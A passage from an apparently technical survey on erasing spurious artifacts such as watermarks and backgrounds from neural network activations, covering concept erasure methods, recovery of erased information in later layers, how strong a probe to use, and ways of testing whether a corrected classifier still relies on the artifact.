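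The carton class is correlated with the watermark in the training data, so the output of a later unit that detects cartons also predicts the watermark. But pasting a watermark onto a picture would not change that output, so the unit has not re-derived the watermark. A test for re-derivation, like a test at the edited layer, therefore needs pictures in which watermark and class are independent.

### Recovery in language models

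In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and then probed all the later layers. When they removed it at one of the first seven layers, probing accuracy ended only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal.

Part of speech is easy to recompute because it depends largely on the word. A later layer that can still recognize "table" can infer that it is probably a noun. INLP also stops once a linear probe's accuracy is within about one percentage point of always guessing the most common class, so it may leave behind information that a nonlinear layer could use. Unless other features in the image reveal a watermark, later layers have nothing comparable from which to recompute it, so they may not recover it to the same extent.

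The experiment affects how to interpret single-layer edits. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. Word prediction changed only mildly for removals before layer 8 and fell most for a removal at layer 11. They infer that the information has its causal effect mainly in layer 11. Another explanation is that later layers can recompute the tags after an early removal, but almost no layers remain to do so after a removal at layer 11. Similarly, a developer who projects out a watermark at an early layer and sees no change in the output could wrongly conclude that the classifier never used it.

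More recently, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied memorized text in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model that can recite passages such as the opening of the MIT software license. They paired seven memorized passages with paraphrases of similar style that the model had not memorized. They then trained a probe on six of the pairs and tested whether it could identify the memorized text in the seventh. The signal gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same procedure on two sets of paraphrases, which corrects for ordinary differences between texts.

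Projecting out the probe's direction at the fourth layer reduced the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161. The signal partly persisted at the fifth layer and partly recovered by the sixth. The model still recited the passages, with the log-probability per token falling by at most 0.116.

The recovery was far from complete. The average gap over all six layers fell from 0.323 to 0.193, which is a loss of 0.78 when summed across the layers. The fourth layer accounts for 0.48 of that, and an edit there can't affect earlier layers, so the fifth and sixth layers must together have lost about 0.30. The gap at the sixth layer was only 0.241 even in the unedited model. The result supports partial re-derivation in one small model tested on seven passages.

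Rupa and Andy trained the model to give memorized texts and their paraphrases equal values along the probe's direction at all six layers, refitting the direction as the model changed. They applied this constraint only to the last token of each text. A new linear probe that averaged over all tokens still scored between 91% and 96% at the third to fifth layers. When they constrained the average instead, the averaging probe scored 55% to 57% at those layers, but a probe at the last layer could again detect the signal with 93% accuracy.

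These figures fit the idea that unedited positions preserve a copy, but they should be read with caution. The researchers count a consistently wrong probe as right, since an attacker could reverse its answers. With so few passages, this also raises the scores of useless probes. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best score across the second to sixth layers reached 92.9% or more in about one case in 20. The highest score under the first constraint, 95.5%, is only slightly above that.

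### Replacing a cue's states in image classifiers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how the influence of a visual cue moves through two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and UrbanCars, where the task is to distinguish urban from country cars. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and another object in the scene, and each matches the class in 95% of training pictures.

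Each picture was paired with a copy that differed only in the cue. A background cue was replaced with a background of the opposite type, such as land with water, and an additional object was removed. Only pairs in which the cue had raised the predicted class's score by at least 0.5 were kept.

Running both pictures through the network gives two activations at each layer, h⁺ with the original cue and h⁻ without it. A mask M marks the positions that lie under the cue. The test replaces the states at those positions:

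h̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻

The rest of the network then continues from h̃. Let z⁺, z⁻ and z̃ be the scores that the originally predicted class receives from the original, the partner and the mixed activation. The *withdrawability* of the cue at that layer is

W = (z⁺ − z̃) / (z⁺ − z⁻)

Suppose the original scores 8 and the partner 5. If replacing the states at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is 0.9, so the edit removes nearly all of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

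A second score, *locality*, measures how much of the difference between the two activations lies at the cue's positions. It is the sum of the lengths of h⁺(u) − h⁻(u) over the cue's positions u, divided by the same sum over all positions. Locality depends only on the activations, so it can fall while W stays high.

This test replaces whole states at the cue's location rather than projecting out a direction, so its results are mainly evidence about how a cue spreads between positions. If the mask covered every position, h̃ would equal h⁻ and W would be 1 at every layer. A low W means the cue's influence has moved to positions outside the mask, and a broader edit could still remove it.

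Wang and Lu call a cue *locked in* from the first layer at which W is at most 0.20 and stays there for three measured layers in a row. They measured 17 layers in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer, and express depth on a scale from 0 to 1. Most cues locked in a little past the middle of the network. Among pairs where locality dropped to half its initial value and the cue locked in, the drop came first in 80% to 89%.

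To see whether lock-in matters for a repair, they trained a small network to fill in the states at the cue's positions from the surrounding states, without access to the partner picture. They applied this edit at each layer and, for each picture, compared the best layer before lock-in with the best layer from lock-in onward. The residual in the table is the distance between the edited prediction and the partner's, divided by the distance before the edit.

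| Dataset and network | Pairs with lock-in | Median lock-in depth | Worst-group accuracy, edit before / after lock-in | Residual, edit before / after lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 94.1% / 86.7% | 0.13 / 0.35 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 95.0% / 86.4% | 0.11 / 0.36 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 77.5% / 71.4% | 0.18 / 0.36 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 79.4% / 72.4% | 0.16 / 0.37 |

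Editing before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than editing after it. The size of this advantage is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers picked the best layer using the correct answer and the partner's prediction, and there are usually more layers to pick from before lock-in than after. They also trained the fill-in network on each picture only at a layer before that picture's lock-in, so it had less training on the cases where it did worse.

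The ordering is the same when no best layer is chosen. Averaged over all settings, the residual was 0.15 for an edit one layer before lock-in, 0.22 at lock-in, 0.30 one layer later and 0.41 three or more layers later. The training problem affects these figures too.

Some loss of control is inevitable in the transformer. A standard vision transformer has an extra class token, which gathers information from the patches and is the only token passed to the head. The mask never includes this token, so replacing the patch tokens after the last block can't change the output, and W must be zero there. The more informative result is that control disappears well before the final blocks for most pictures.

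Wang and Lu also tried larger masks, which delayed lock-in but did not prevent it, as one would expect if the cue keeps spreading. Replacing random positions, or swapping a background for another of the same type, didn't produce the same pattern. In 6.3% of pairs the cue locked in before there was a usable layer to edit, and this happened more often with small, localized cues. A watermark is such a cue, so a developer who edits only the positions under it may have to do so in a very early layer.

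### A single-layer projection that held

In the same study, Wang and Lu found evidence that an artifact does not always return. They balanced the data so that cue and class were independent, applied INLP or LEACE at one layer of their classifiers, and then trained a new linear probe on the last activation before the head. Before the edit, such a probe identified the cue with 92.4% accuracy. After edits applied only at the cue's positions, it scored 51.8% with INLP and 50.9% with LEACE. With LEACE applied everywhere, it scored 50.4%, where chance was 50%. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 61.8% to about 82% with each of the three edits.

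This result is closer to the watermark problem than the language results are, and linear probing showed no sign that later layers rebuilt the removed information. However, the layer was chosen for each dataset and network using validation images, so the result shows only that a good layer existed, perhaps one with few layers after it. A projection at an arbitrary layer might not keep the information from returning, and a nonlinear probe might have found more.

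Wang and Lu nevertheless conclude that the predictions kept some dependence on the cue, because the residual after these edits was between 0.27 and 0.31. That inference is weak for backgrounds, because the partner picture has the opposite background. A residual of zero would mean that the network treats a bird on water as if it were on land. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would treat both pictures alike and match neither of the original predictions exactly. If a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% on water and 10% on land, and a perfect repair makes it 50% on both, the residual is 0.28 by the study's distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Residuals of that size are therefore compatible with complete removal of the background cue. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the additional objects in UrbanCars, whose partner pictures lack the object.

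Deleting the remaining watermark signal at a late layer can fail to undo its effect, because earlier layers may already have turned the watermark into ordinary evidence for "carton". A probe for the watermark would not reveal this extra evidence, and the edit would have to remove it too. Elazar and colleagues suggest something similar for phrase boundaries in BERT. A probe at the last layer found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information there slightly improved word prediction. They tentatively suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

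### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can restore what an edit removes, an obvious response is to edit every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the activations at the first layer and apply it, then pass the edited activations through the next block and fit a new LEACE edit to the result. They repeat this to the end of the network.

The order of the edits matters because each one changes the activations at every later layer. An edit fitted to the original network removes the mean difference a layer had originally, which may differ from the one it has after earlier edits. LEACE makes the procedure practical because each edit is small, whereas repeating INLP at every layer makes a language model produce gibberish.

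Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and the same number to test them. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random control deleted an equal number of random directions at every layer. Like LEACE, SAL (spectral attribute removal) equalizes the means, but it changes the activations more.

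| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
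| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a rule based only on how common each token is. Removing the same kind of information from a single early layer of BERT had little effect, although the results aren't directly comparable because the models differ.

Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. That is plausible, since grammar matters for predicting almost every word. But some of the increase in error comes from damage unrelated to part of speech. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, yet SAL raised the error much more. LEACE may also do some needless damage, and small changes at every layer can add up. Scrubbing an artifact should raise the error less than scrubbing part of speech, because recognizing cartons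 doesn't require watermarks.

The artifact can survive scrubbing in several ways, one of which depends on where the edit is made. Belrose and colleagues edit the input to each block immediately after normalization. In both model families, the skip connection branches off before normalization, so the edit changes the block's input but not the running sum. The original artifact can still reach the output layer through the skip connections. A developer who scrubs an image classifier this way needs one more edit directly before the output layer.

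Nonlinear traces of the artifact also survive the edits. In the variance example, the edit at the first layer does nothing because the means are already equal. The next block can compute |x| and use it before the next edit takes effect. That edit equalizes the means of |x|, but the standard deviations are still 0.60 on clean pictures and 1.81 on watermarked ones, so the following block can separate the two groups again, and later blocks can do the same. If the last edit comes just before a linear head, it guarantees that the two groups have equal average scores, but their decisions can still differ.

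For images, the developer also has to choose what to treat as a layer's activation. A single edit fitted to maps averaged over positions fails in the two-position example, no matter how many layers it covers. Fitting a separate edit to each position would remove the mean difference everywhere, but it requires enough images to estimate the difference at each position. Any estimation error leaves a small linear trace at every layer that the next block can use.

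Belrose and colleagues want scrubbing tested on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with checks that the network's behavior changes as expected. Removing a watermark would be a good test. They also raise the possibility of scrubbing a network during training, but leave open whether the network would then learn a completely nonlinear encoding that the edits would miss.

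## How strong a probe should test for removal

A developer who has projected out a watermark can check the result with a linear probe, a small neural network or something larger, and the answers may disagree. This creates a dilemma:

1. To test whether an edit has removed an artifact, a developer has to train some probe on the edited activations.
2. If a weak probe fails, the artifact may still be readable, because a stronger probe might find it.
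3. If a strong probe succeeds, the edit may still have worked, because the probe may have memorized its examples or inferred the artifact from features that the classifier is supposed to keep.
4. So a weak probe can approve an edit that failed, and a strong probe can reject an edit that worked.

Weak probes do miss artifacts. For example, linear probes missed gender information that remained in BERT's activations after linear erasure. Strong probes can mislead too, to a degree that depends mostly on the images used to train and test them.

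### A fresh probe against the one used in training

A probe can also be too weak because of when it was trained. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding each tweeter's race, using dialect as a proxy for race. In this adversarial training, a probe (the adversary) learns to predict race from the network's encoding of a tweet, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

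After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where chance was 50%. A fresh probe with the same architecture, trained on the finished encodings of the same tweets, reached 56.0%. A fresh probe reached 59.7% on new tweets. In three other combinations of task and attribute, fresh probes scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, although the adversaries had also ended near 50%.

A fresh probe can still recover the information, probably because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, and other weights can still detect it. Making the adversary larger did not reliably help. For sentiment and race, hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units did no better than the original 300. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8%. A developer should therefore never report the score of a probe that was used to make the edit.

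### Total information and usable information

Information theory offers a definition of removal that does not depend on any particular probe. If half the pictures have the watermark, the uncertainty about whether a given picture has it is 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(A; h) between the artifact A and the activation h is the average number of bits by which knowing h reduces this uncertainty, for a reader with unlimited computing power who knows the true distribution. An edit computes h' from h alone, so it cannot add information:

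I(A; h') ≤ I(A; h)

This is the data-processing inequality. On this definition, removal is complete when I(A; h') is zero.

Most projections, however, do not bring the information close to zero. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences, a lookup table could in principle turn the activations back into the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Similarly, projecting one direction out of a layer with hundreds of units will almost never give two different digital photographs identical activations, so a complete lookup table could still identify the picture, and with it the watermark. In the two-unit example at the start, projection removed all the information only because the watermark moved every picture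 by exactly the same vector.

No real reader has such a table. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(A | h) be the lowest average of −log₂ f(A | h) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f(A | h) is the probability it assigns to the true label. Let H_V(A) be the lowest average without access to h. The *usable information* is

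I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

The family V must include predictors that ignore h, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is logistic regression, usable information is zero exactly when the layer is linearly guarded.

In the variance example, the mutual information between the coordinate x and the watermark is about 0.27 bits. Logistic regression can use none of it from x, but can use all of it if the next layer computes x². Computation can thus create usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which gives a reader with unlimited computing power no new information but makes a message much easier to read. Later layers also create usable information when they re-derive a watermark.

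Usable information makes the claim of removal precise, but a developer still has to choose a family of probes. A larger family needs more data. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error with two terms, one that grows with the complexity of the family and one that shrinks with the number of examples. With few pictures, a large neural network can therefore miss an artifact that a linear probe would find.

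### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Any probe q that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(A; h) ≥ H(A) − H_q(A | h)

where H_q(A | h) is the probe's average loss on new data, in bits. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Choosing a weak probe on purpose only makes the estimate worse. They also reject the worry that a strong probe might have "just learned the task" instead of reading the representation, because in information theory there is no difference between the two.

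Their own measurements show how far real probes are from the theoretical ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Since BERT's activations in principle identify the word, they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. So even the best of many probes gives only a lower bound on the information present, and its failure doesn't prove that the information was removed.

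Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who prefer simple probes may care about how easy a feature is to extract. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

### Control tasks and memorization

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by memorizing. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and train the probe to predict these tags. Because the tags have no linguistic pattern, the probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

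A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

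Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes probes for memorizing well, although much of language is memorized. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. It reports a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective according to other evidence. A representation that clearly stores each word's identity makes random tags easier to learn, so the control score depends on the representation too.

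Memorization is easier to rule out for watermarks than in the language experiments, where it helped because the same words occurred in both training and test sentences. Memorizing the labels of individual photographs doesn't help a probe classify new ones. Memorization can still help when something recurs across the split, such as a patient with several X-rays that all show a chest tube. The developer can then put all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split. With pasted watermarks, the clean and watermarked versions of a photograph should likewise stay together. Above-chance accuracy on new pictures then can't come from memorized examples.

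### Measuring the effort of reading

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a feature is to read as well as how accurately a probe can read it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small block of labels without using the activations. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The *description length* is the total number of bits sent, which is small if the probe becomes accurate after a few examples. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and gave similar results.

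The table shows their results for ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Without the activations, sending the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
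| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet the real tags still have a shorter description length, which indicates that they are easier to learn.

The same measure can distinguish between two repairs that leave the watermark equally detectable. Suppose that after either repair, a probe trained on plenty of pictures detects the watermark with 95% accuracy, but it needs 100 pictures to reach that accuracy after the first repair and 5,000 after the second. If the probe does no better than chance until then, sending 10,000 labels takes about 2,900 bits after the first repair and 6,400 after the second. Both totals are below 10,000 bits, so the watermark is still readable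 in both cases, and the second repair has only made it harder for a probe to learn to detect.

### When the class predicts the artifact

A strong probe can also succeed by inferring the artifact from features that the edit was right to keep. Suppose watermark and class agree on 95% of the pictures, with cartons and other objects equally common. If an edit removes the watermark perfectly and leaves the class intact, a probe can answer "watermarked" for every carton and be right 95% of the time. If it can recognize the class in only 90% of the pictures, it is right with probability

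0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

Both probes score 50% on pictures where watermark and class are independent. So even after a perfect edit, a probe could score 95% on the correlated pictures.

A probe trained on correlated pictures can miss watermark information even when it is tested on decorrelated ones. Suppose a layer stores the class exactly, and another coordinate still carries part of the watermark information after the edit. That coordinate has mean 0.7 on watermarked pictures, mean −0.7 on clean ones and variance 1 in both groups. A probe trained on decorrelated pictures relies on that coordinate and scores 75.8%. Logistic regression trained on the correlated pictures gives most of the weight to the class, so it scores only 54% on decorrelated pictures. From the second score, the developer would conclude that the edit had nearly worked. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by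 both training and testing their fresh probes on data in which race and sentiment were independent.

If the developer can't paste in or remove the artifact, as with a chest tube, one option is to train a separate probe within each class, so that the probe can't use the class to detect the artifact. Each probe should be scored by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracy on pictures with the artifact and its accuracy on pictures without it. Otherwise, a probe that always gives the same answer would score 96% on the cartons in the earlier test set. Even within a class, a probe may still use indirect clues. Among patients with a collapsed lung, for example, those with a tube may have more severe disease, and the probe could detect the severity instead of the tube.

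Another option is to measure what the activation adds once the class is known. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on the baseline information, here the class, and another on the baseline plus the activation, then compares their losses. In the 95% example, the class alone removes 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the watermark, so the activation can remove at most the remaining 0.29.

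A control task can serve the same purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states of a language model will succeed when patched into another run. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes beat this control. For watermarks, the developer would shuffle the labels within each class and check whether the real probe beats one trained on the shuffled labels.

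### Why removal methods pick up the class

The same confusion between artifact and class affects methods that use a probe to make the edit. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the class even when the artifact's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the watermark and the second encodes the class. Watermarked cartons lie at (1, 1), clean other objects at (−1, −1), watermarked other objects at (3, −1) and clean cartons at (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always identifies the watermark, with a margin of 1. But a probe that adds the two coordinates is also always right, and its margin is 1.41, so a support vector machine learns that probe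 instead. Projecting out its direction sends watermarked cartons and clean other objects, normally the two largest groups, to the same point. This damages the class information, and the watermark remains readable in the two smaller groups.

To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to language classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature, because every example they were trained on had the same value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. When feature and class were correlated in the data given to INLP, it eventually reduced a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to random guessing, and two tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. Stopping early was not safe either, because the classifier could become more sensitive to the feature before its accuracy fell. On artificial text where feature and class agreed in 80% of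 examples, changing the feature shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points when accuracy began to fall, which was more than before INLP.

They also found the predicted floor in a probe's accuracy. After adversarial training on the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy leveled off above 50%, and this level was higher when the correlation was stronger. They point out that a score at this level doesn't show that the feature is gone, because a probe can reach it whether or not the feature's own signal remains.

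### Edits that pass a linear test

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) shows how much the assessment of an edit can depend on the probe. Pont and Garth took Waterbirds activations from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reduced them to 128 dimensions and erased background information. Background and bird type matched 95% of the time in the training pictures but were independent in the test pictures. Pont and Garth kept only edits after which a linear probe had a balanced accuracy below 55%. They then trained linear probes within each class and a nonlinear probe on all the pictures.

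The paper's own method has two versions. One transforms the activations so that a later erasure method damages class information less, and the other erases background information directly. The table converts the paper's leakage scores to balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy of a new linear bird classifier.

| Edit | Linear probes within each class | Nonlinear probe | Worst-group accuracy |
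|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 89.9% | 56.5% |
| INLP | 80.3% | 85.5% | 27.9% |
| LEACE | 86.2% | 87.3% | 13.7% |
| KRaM | 72.3% | 70.4% | 9.1% |
| Their transformation, then LEACE | 80.4% | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| Their direct erasure | 76.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |

Every edit in the table passed the linear test but left the background readable. The test pictures were balanced, so the probes can't have scored this well by recognizing the bird. Adding the transformation before LEACE made the background harder to read within each class but slightly easier to read with the nonlinear probe, so which edit removed more depends on the probe.

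The nonlinear probe could have succeeded even if the network encoded the background linearly. When artifact and class are correlated, LEACE can leave a linear difference within each class, as in the earlier carton example. A nonlinear probe can then detect the watermark by applying one threshold to cartons and another to everything else.

The researchers also erased gender from BERT's activations for biographies of surgeons and nurses. Gender and profession matched in 88% of the test examples, so a probe that identified profession perfectly but had no other information about gender would have a balanced accuracy of 88.2%. After KRaM, the nonlinear probe scored 88.3%, which by itself is not evidence that separate gender information remained. However, the probes within each profession had a balanced accuracy of 79.4%, which is evidence that it did.

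### Tests without a trained probe

Some researchers try to avoid the question of probe strength by not training a probe. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, propose *indicator tasks*, which look for a feature directly in the distances or similarities between activations. They removed gender bias from BERT's word activations with RLACE, a linear method, after excluding explicitly gendered words such as "queen". A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%.

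Two indicators barely changed. One measures whether biased words are closer to words about careers or words about family, and its score fell from 1.17 to 1.13. The other measures whether a biased word's 100 nearest neighbors share its bias, and the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.601. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should report indicators alongside probes.

Indicators can't memorize training labels, but they have the same confound as strong probes. The activation for "lipstick" may stay close to those for "pink" and "skirts" because these words have related meanings, which an edit that removes only gender should preserve. The neighbors would still share a bias even if the edit had worked. Indicators can also miss a feature that a linear probe detects perfectly. If a watermark changes one noiseless unit by 0.1 while hundreds of other units vary widely with the object, the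 watermark hardly affects which pictures are neighbors.

For a watermark, a neighbor test is most useful on pictures that occur both with and without it. The test should exclude each picture's own counterpart from its neighbors. If the edit has worked, half of the remaining neighbors should have the watermark. A higher share among the neighbors of watermarked pictures would show that information about the watermark remains, but a share of one half would be weak evidence of removal.

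### Choosing a probe and a standard

With decorrelated data and a proper split, the third premise of the dilemma is much weaker. If a developer pastes watermarks at random and a probe detects them in new pictures, the edited activations contain information about the watermark, however complex the probe is. To claim that a watermark is unreadable, the developer should therefore try the strongest probes that the data can support. It is still difficult to interpret a probe's failure, and to decide whether a signal that only a very strong probe can find matters for the classifier.

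One proposal is to report results for a range of probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against complexity and keeps each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. A developer could do this with linear probes, decision trees and neural networks of several sizes, and also vary the number of training pictures. The plot won't always rank two edits, since their curves may cross, as they would for LEACE with and without the transformation. But it shows which probes a claim of removal covers.

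For a developer who wants to know what the classifier itself could read, a more natural choice is a probe built like the classifier's own later layers. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that a probe's design should follow from the research goal. To test what information a component could use, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends a probe with the same architecture as that component. After an edit to the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the probe would have the same architecture as the three layers that follow, but with a new output for the watermark. It should be trained once from the classifier's own weights and once from random ones. If the watermark still raises the average "carton" score, the copied weights already compute a score that differs on average between watermarked and clean pictures, and the new output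 can use that score to detect the watermark.

Such a probe must also receive everything the remaining layers receive, including every position and any copy that bypasses the edit through a skip connection. Its success shows only that layers of this shape could learn to read the watermark, because the probe was trained to detect watermarks and the classifier was not. Following the principle directly below the output layer means using a linear probe, which can be too weak, as in the earlier example with four clusters.

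Chance accuracy may also be the wrong standard, because networks often encode features they had no reason to use. A reference network trained without the correlation shows how much information to expect. Elazar and Goldberg's results include such a comparison, although they did not present it as a test of removal. When race and sentiment were independent in training, a fresh probe could predict race from the encodings with 64.5% accuracy. When 80% of the tweets followed the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose to 73.5%, and adversarial training reduced it to 60.6%. The adversarial training failed when measured against chance, but it left less information about race than there was in the network trained without the correlation.

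Kumar and colleagues use a reference classifier to judge predictions instead. They train it on examples that all have the same value of the artifact, so the artifact can't help it. They then compare the accuracy of the two classifiers on the groups where artifact and class disagree:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of the reference)|

If the tested classifier gets 60% of these examples right and the reference gets 80%, the *spuriousness score* ψ is 0.25. The reference may also perform poorly if suitable data are scarce. In the carton test set, the watermarked pictures include 480 cartons and only 20 other objects, so a classifier trained on such pictures could learn little about what the other objects look like.

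They propose the score partly because Elazar and Goldberg counted adversarial training as a failure whenever a newly trained probe could still predict the attribute, whether or not the classifier used it.

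## Does the corrected classifier still use the artifact?

A classifier relies on an artifact to the extent that its output changes when the artifact is added to or removed from a picture and the rest of the picture stays the same. A probe can't measure this because it is a separate model and can use information that the classifier ignores. Researchers instead compare pairs of pictures, measure accuracy in separate groups, or compute scores that attribute the output to parts of the input. These estimates sometimes differ for the same corrected classifier.

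### Pairs of pictures

Let s(x) be the score a network gives to "carton" for a clean picture x, and let x⁺ be the same picture with a watermark. The watermark's effect on that picture is

Δ(x) = s(x⁺) − s(x)

The average of Δ can hide reliance. If the watermark raises the score by 3 on half the pictures and lowers it by 3 on the other half, Δ averages 0, although its average absolute value is 3. A single class score can also exaggerate reliance. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a watermark that adds 2 to every class score changes no probability. A safer test also measures changes in the probabilities and counts how often the predicted class changes.

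A pasted artifact may also cover something the classifier needs. Bareeva and colleagues pasted a green box onto pictures of artificial birds, and in one example the box hides much of the beak. A change in the score could come from the hidden beak. One control is to paste a box in the same place, but in a color that never appeared in training, and compare the two effects.

Averaging over many images where the artifact barely shows understates its effect in images where it is visible. Dreyer and colleagues found that a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes the activations, and neither does brightening an X-ray that is already bright.

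### Accuracy by group

Pairs of images that differ only in the artifact are hard to make for some artifacts, such as a chest tube. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires only labeled images, but the accuracy can be low because the classifier relies on the artifact or because the group is hard to classify for other reasons.

In an extreme case, Bareeva and colleagues put the green box into a third of the training pictures of one kind of bird, relabeled those pictures as a second kind, and trained a VGG16 to distinguish the two. The network classified only 27.3% of the test pictures with a box correctly. After P-ClArC, this fell to 0%, which looks like even stronger reliance on the box.

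However, accuracy on clean pictures had also fallen, from 98.8% to 59.9%, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 37.5%. A network that puts every clean picture into the larger class gets exactly these two figures, if F1 is averaged over the classes. The box had apparently stopped affecting the decision because the network assigned every bird to the same class. If it had assigned them all to the other class, accuracy on the pictures with a box would have been 100%, but the classifier would have been no more useful.

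The accuracy gap between pictures of one class with and without the artifact better indicates how much the classifier relies on it, as long as the two groups are otherwise equally difficult. The gap should be read alongside the two accuracies, since a classifier that always gives the same answer also has a gap of zero.

Small groups add chance errors to the measured accuracy. Suppose a repaired network classifies 30% of a minority group correctly, and the validation set has two pictures from that group. The network has a 9% chance of classifying both correctly. If a developer tries 50 such repairs and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on the two pictures.

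### Heatmaps and sensitivity scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class score back through the network, dividing the score that reaches each unit among the inputs that contributed to that unit. The result is a heatmap of the image. If the artifact's location is known, the share of relevance that falls there estimates how much the classifier relies on the artifact.

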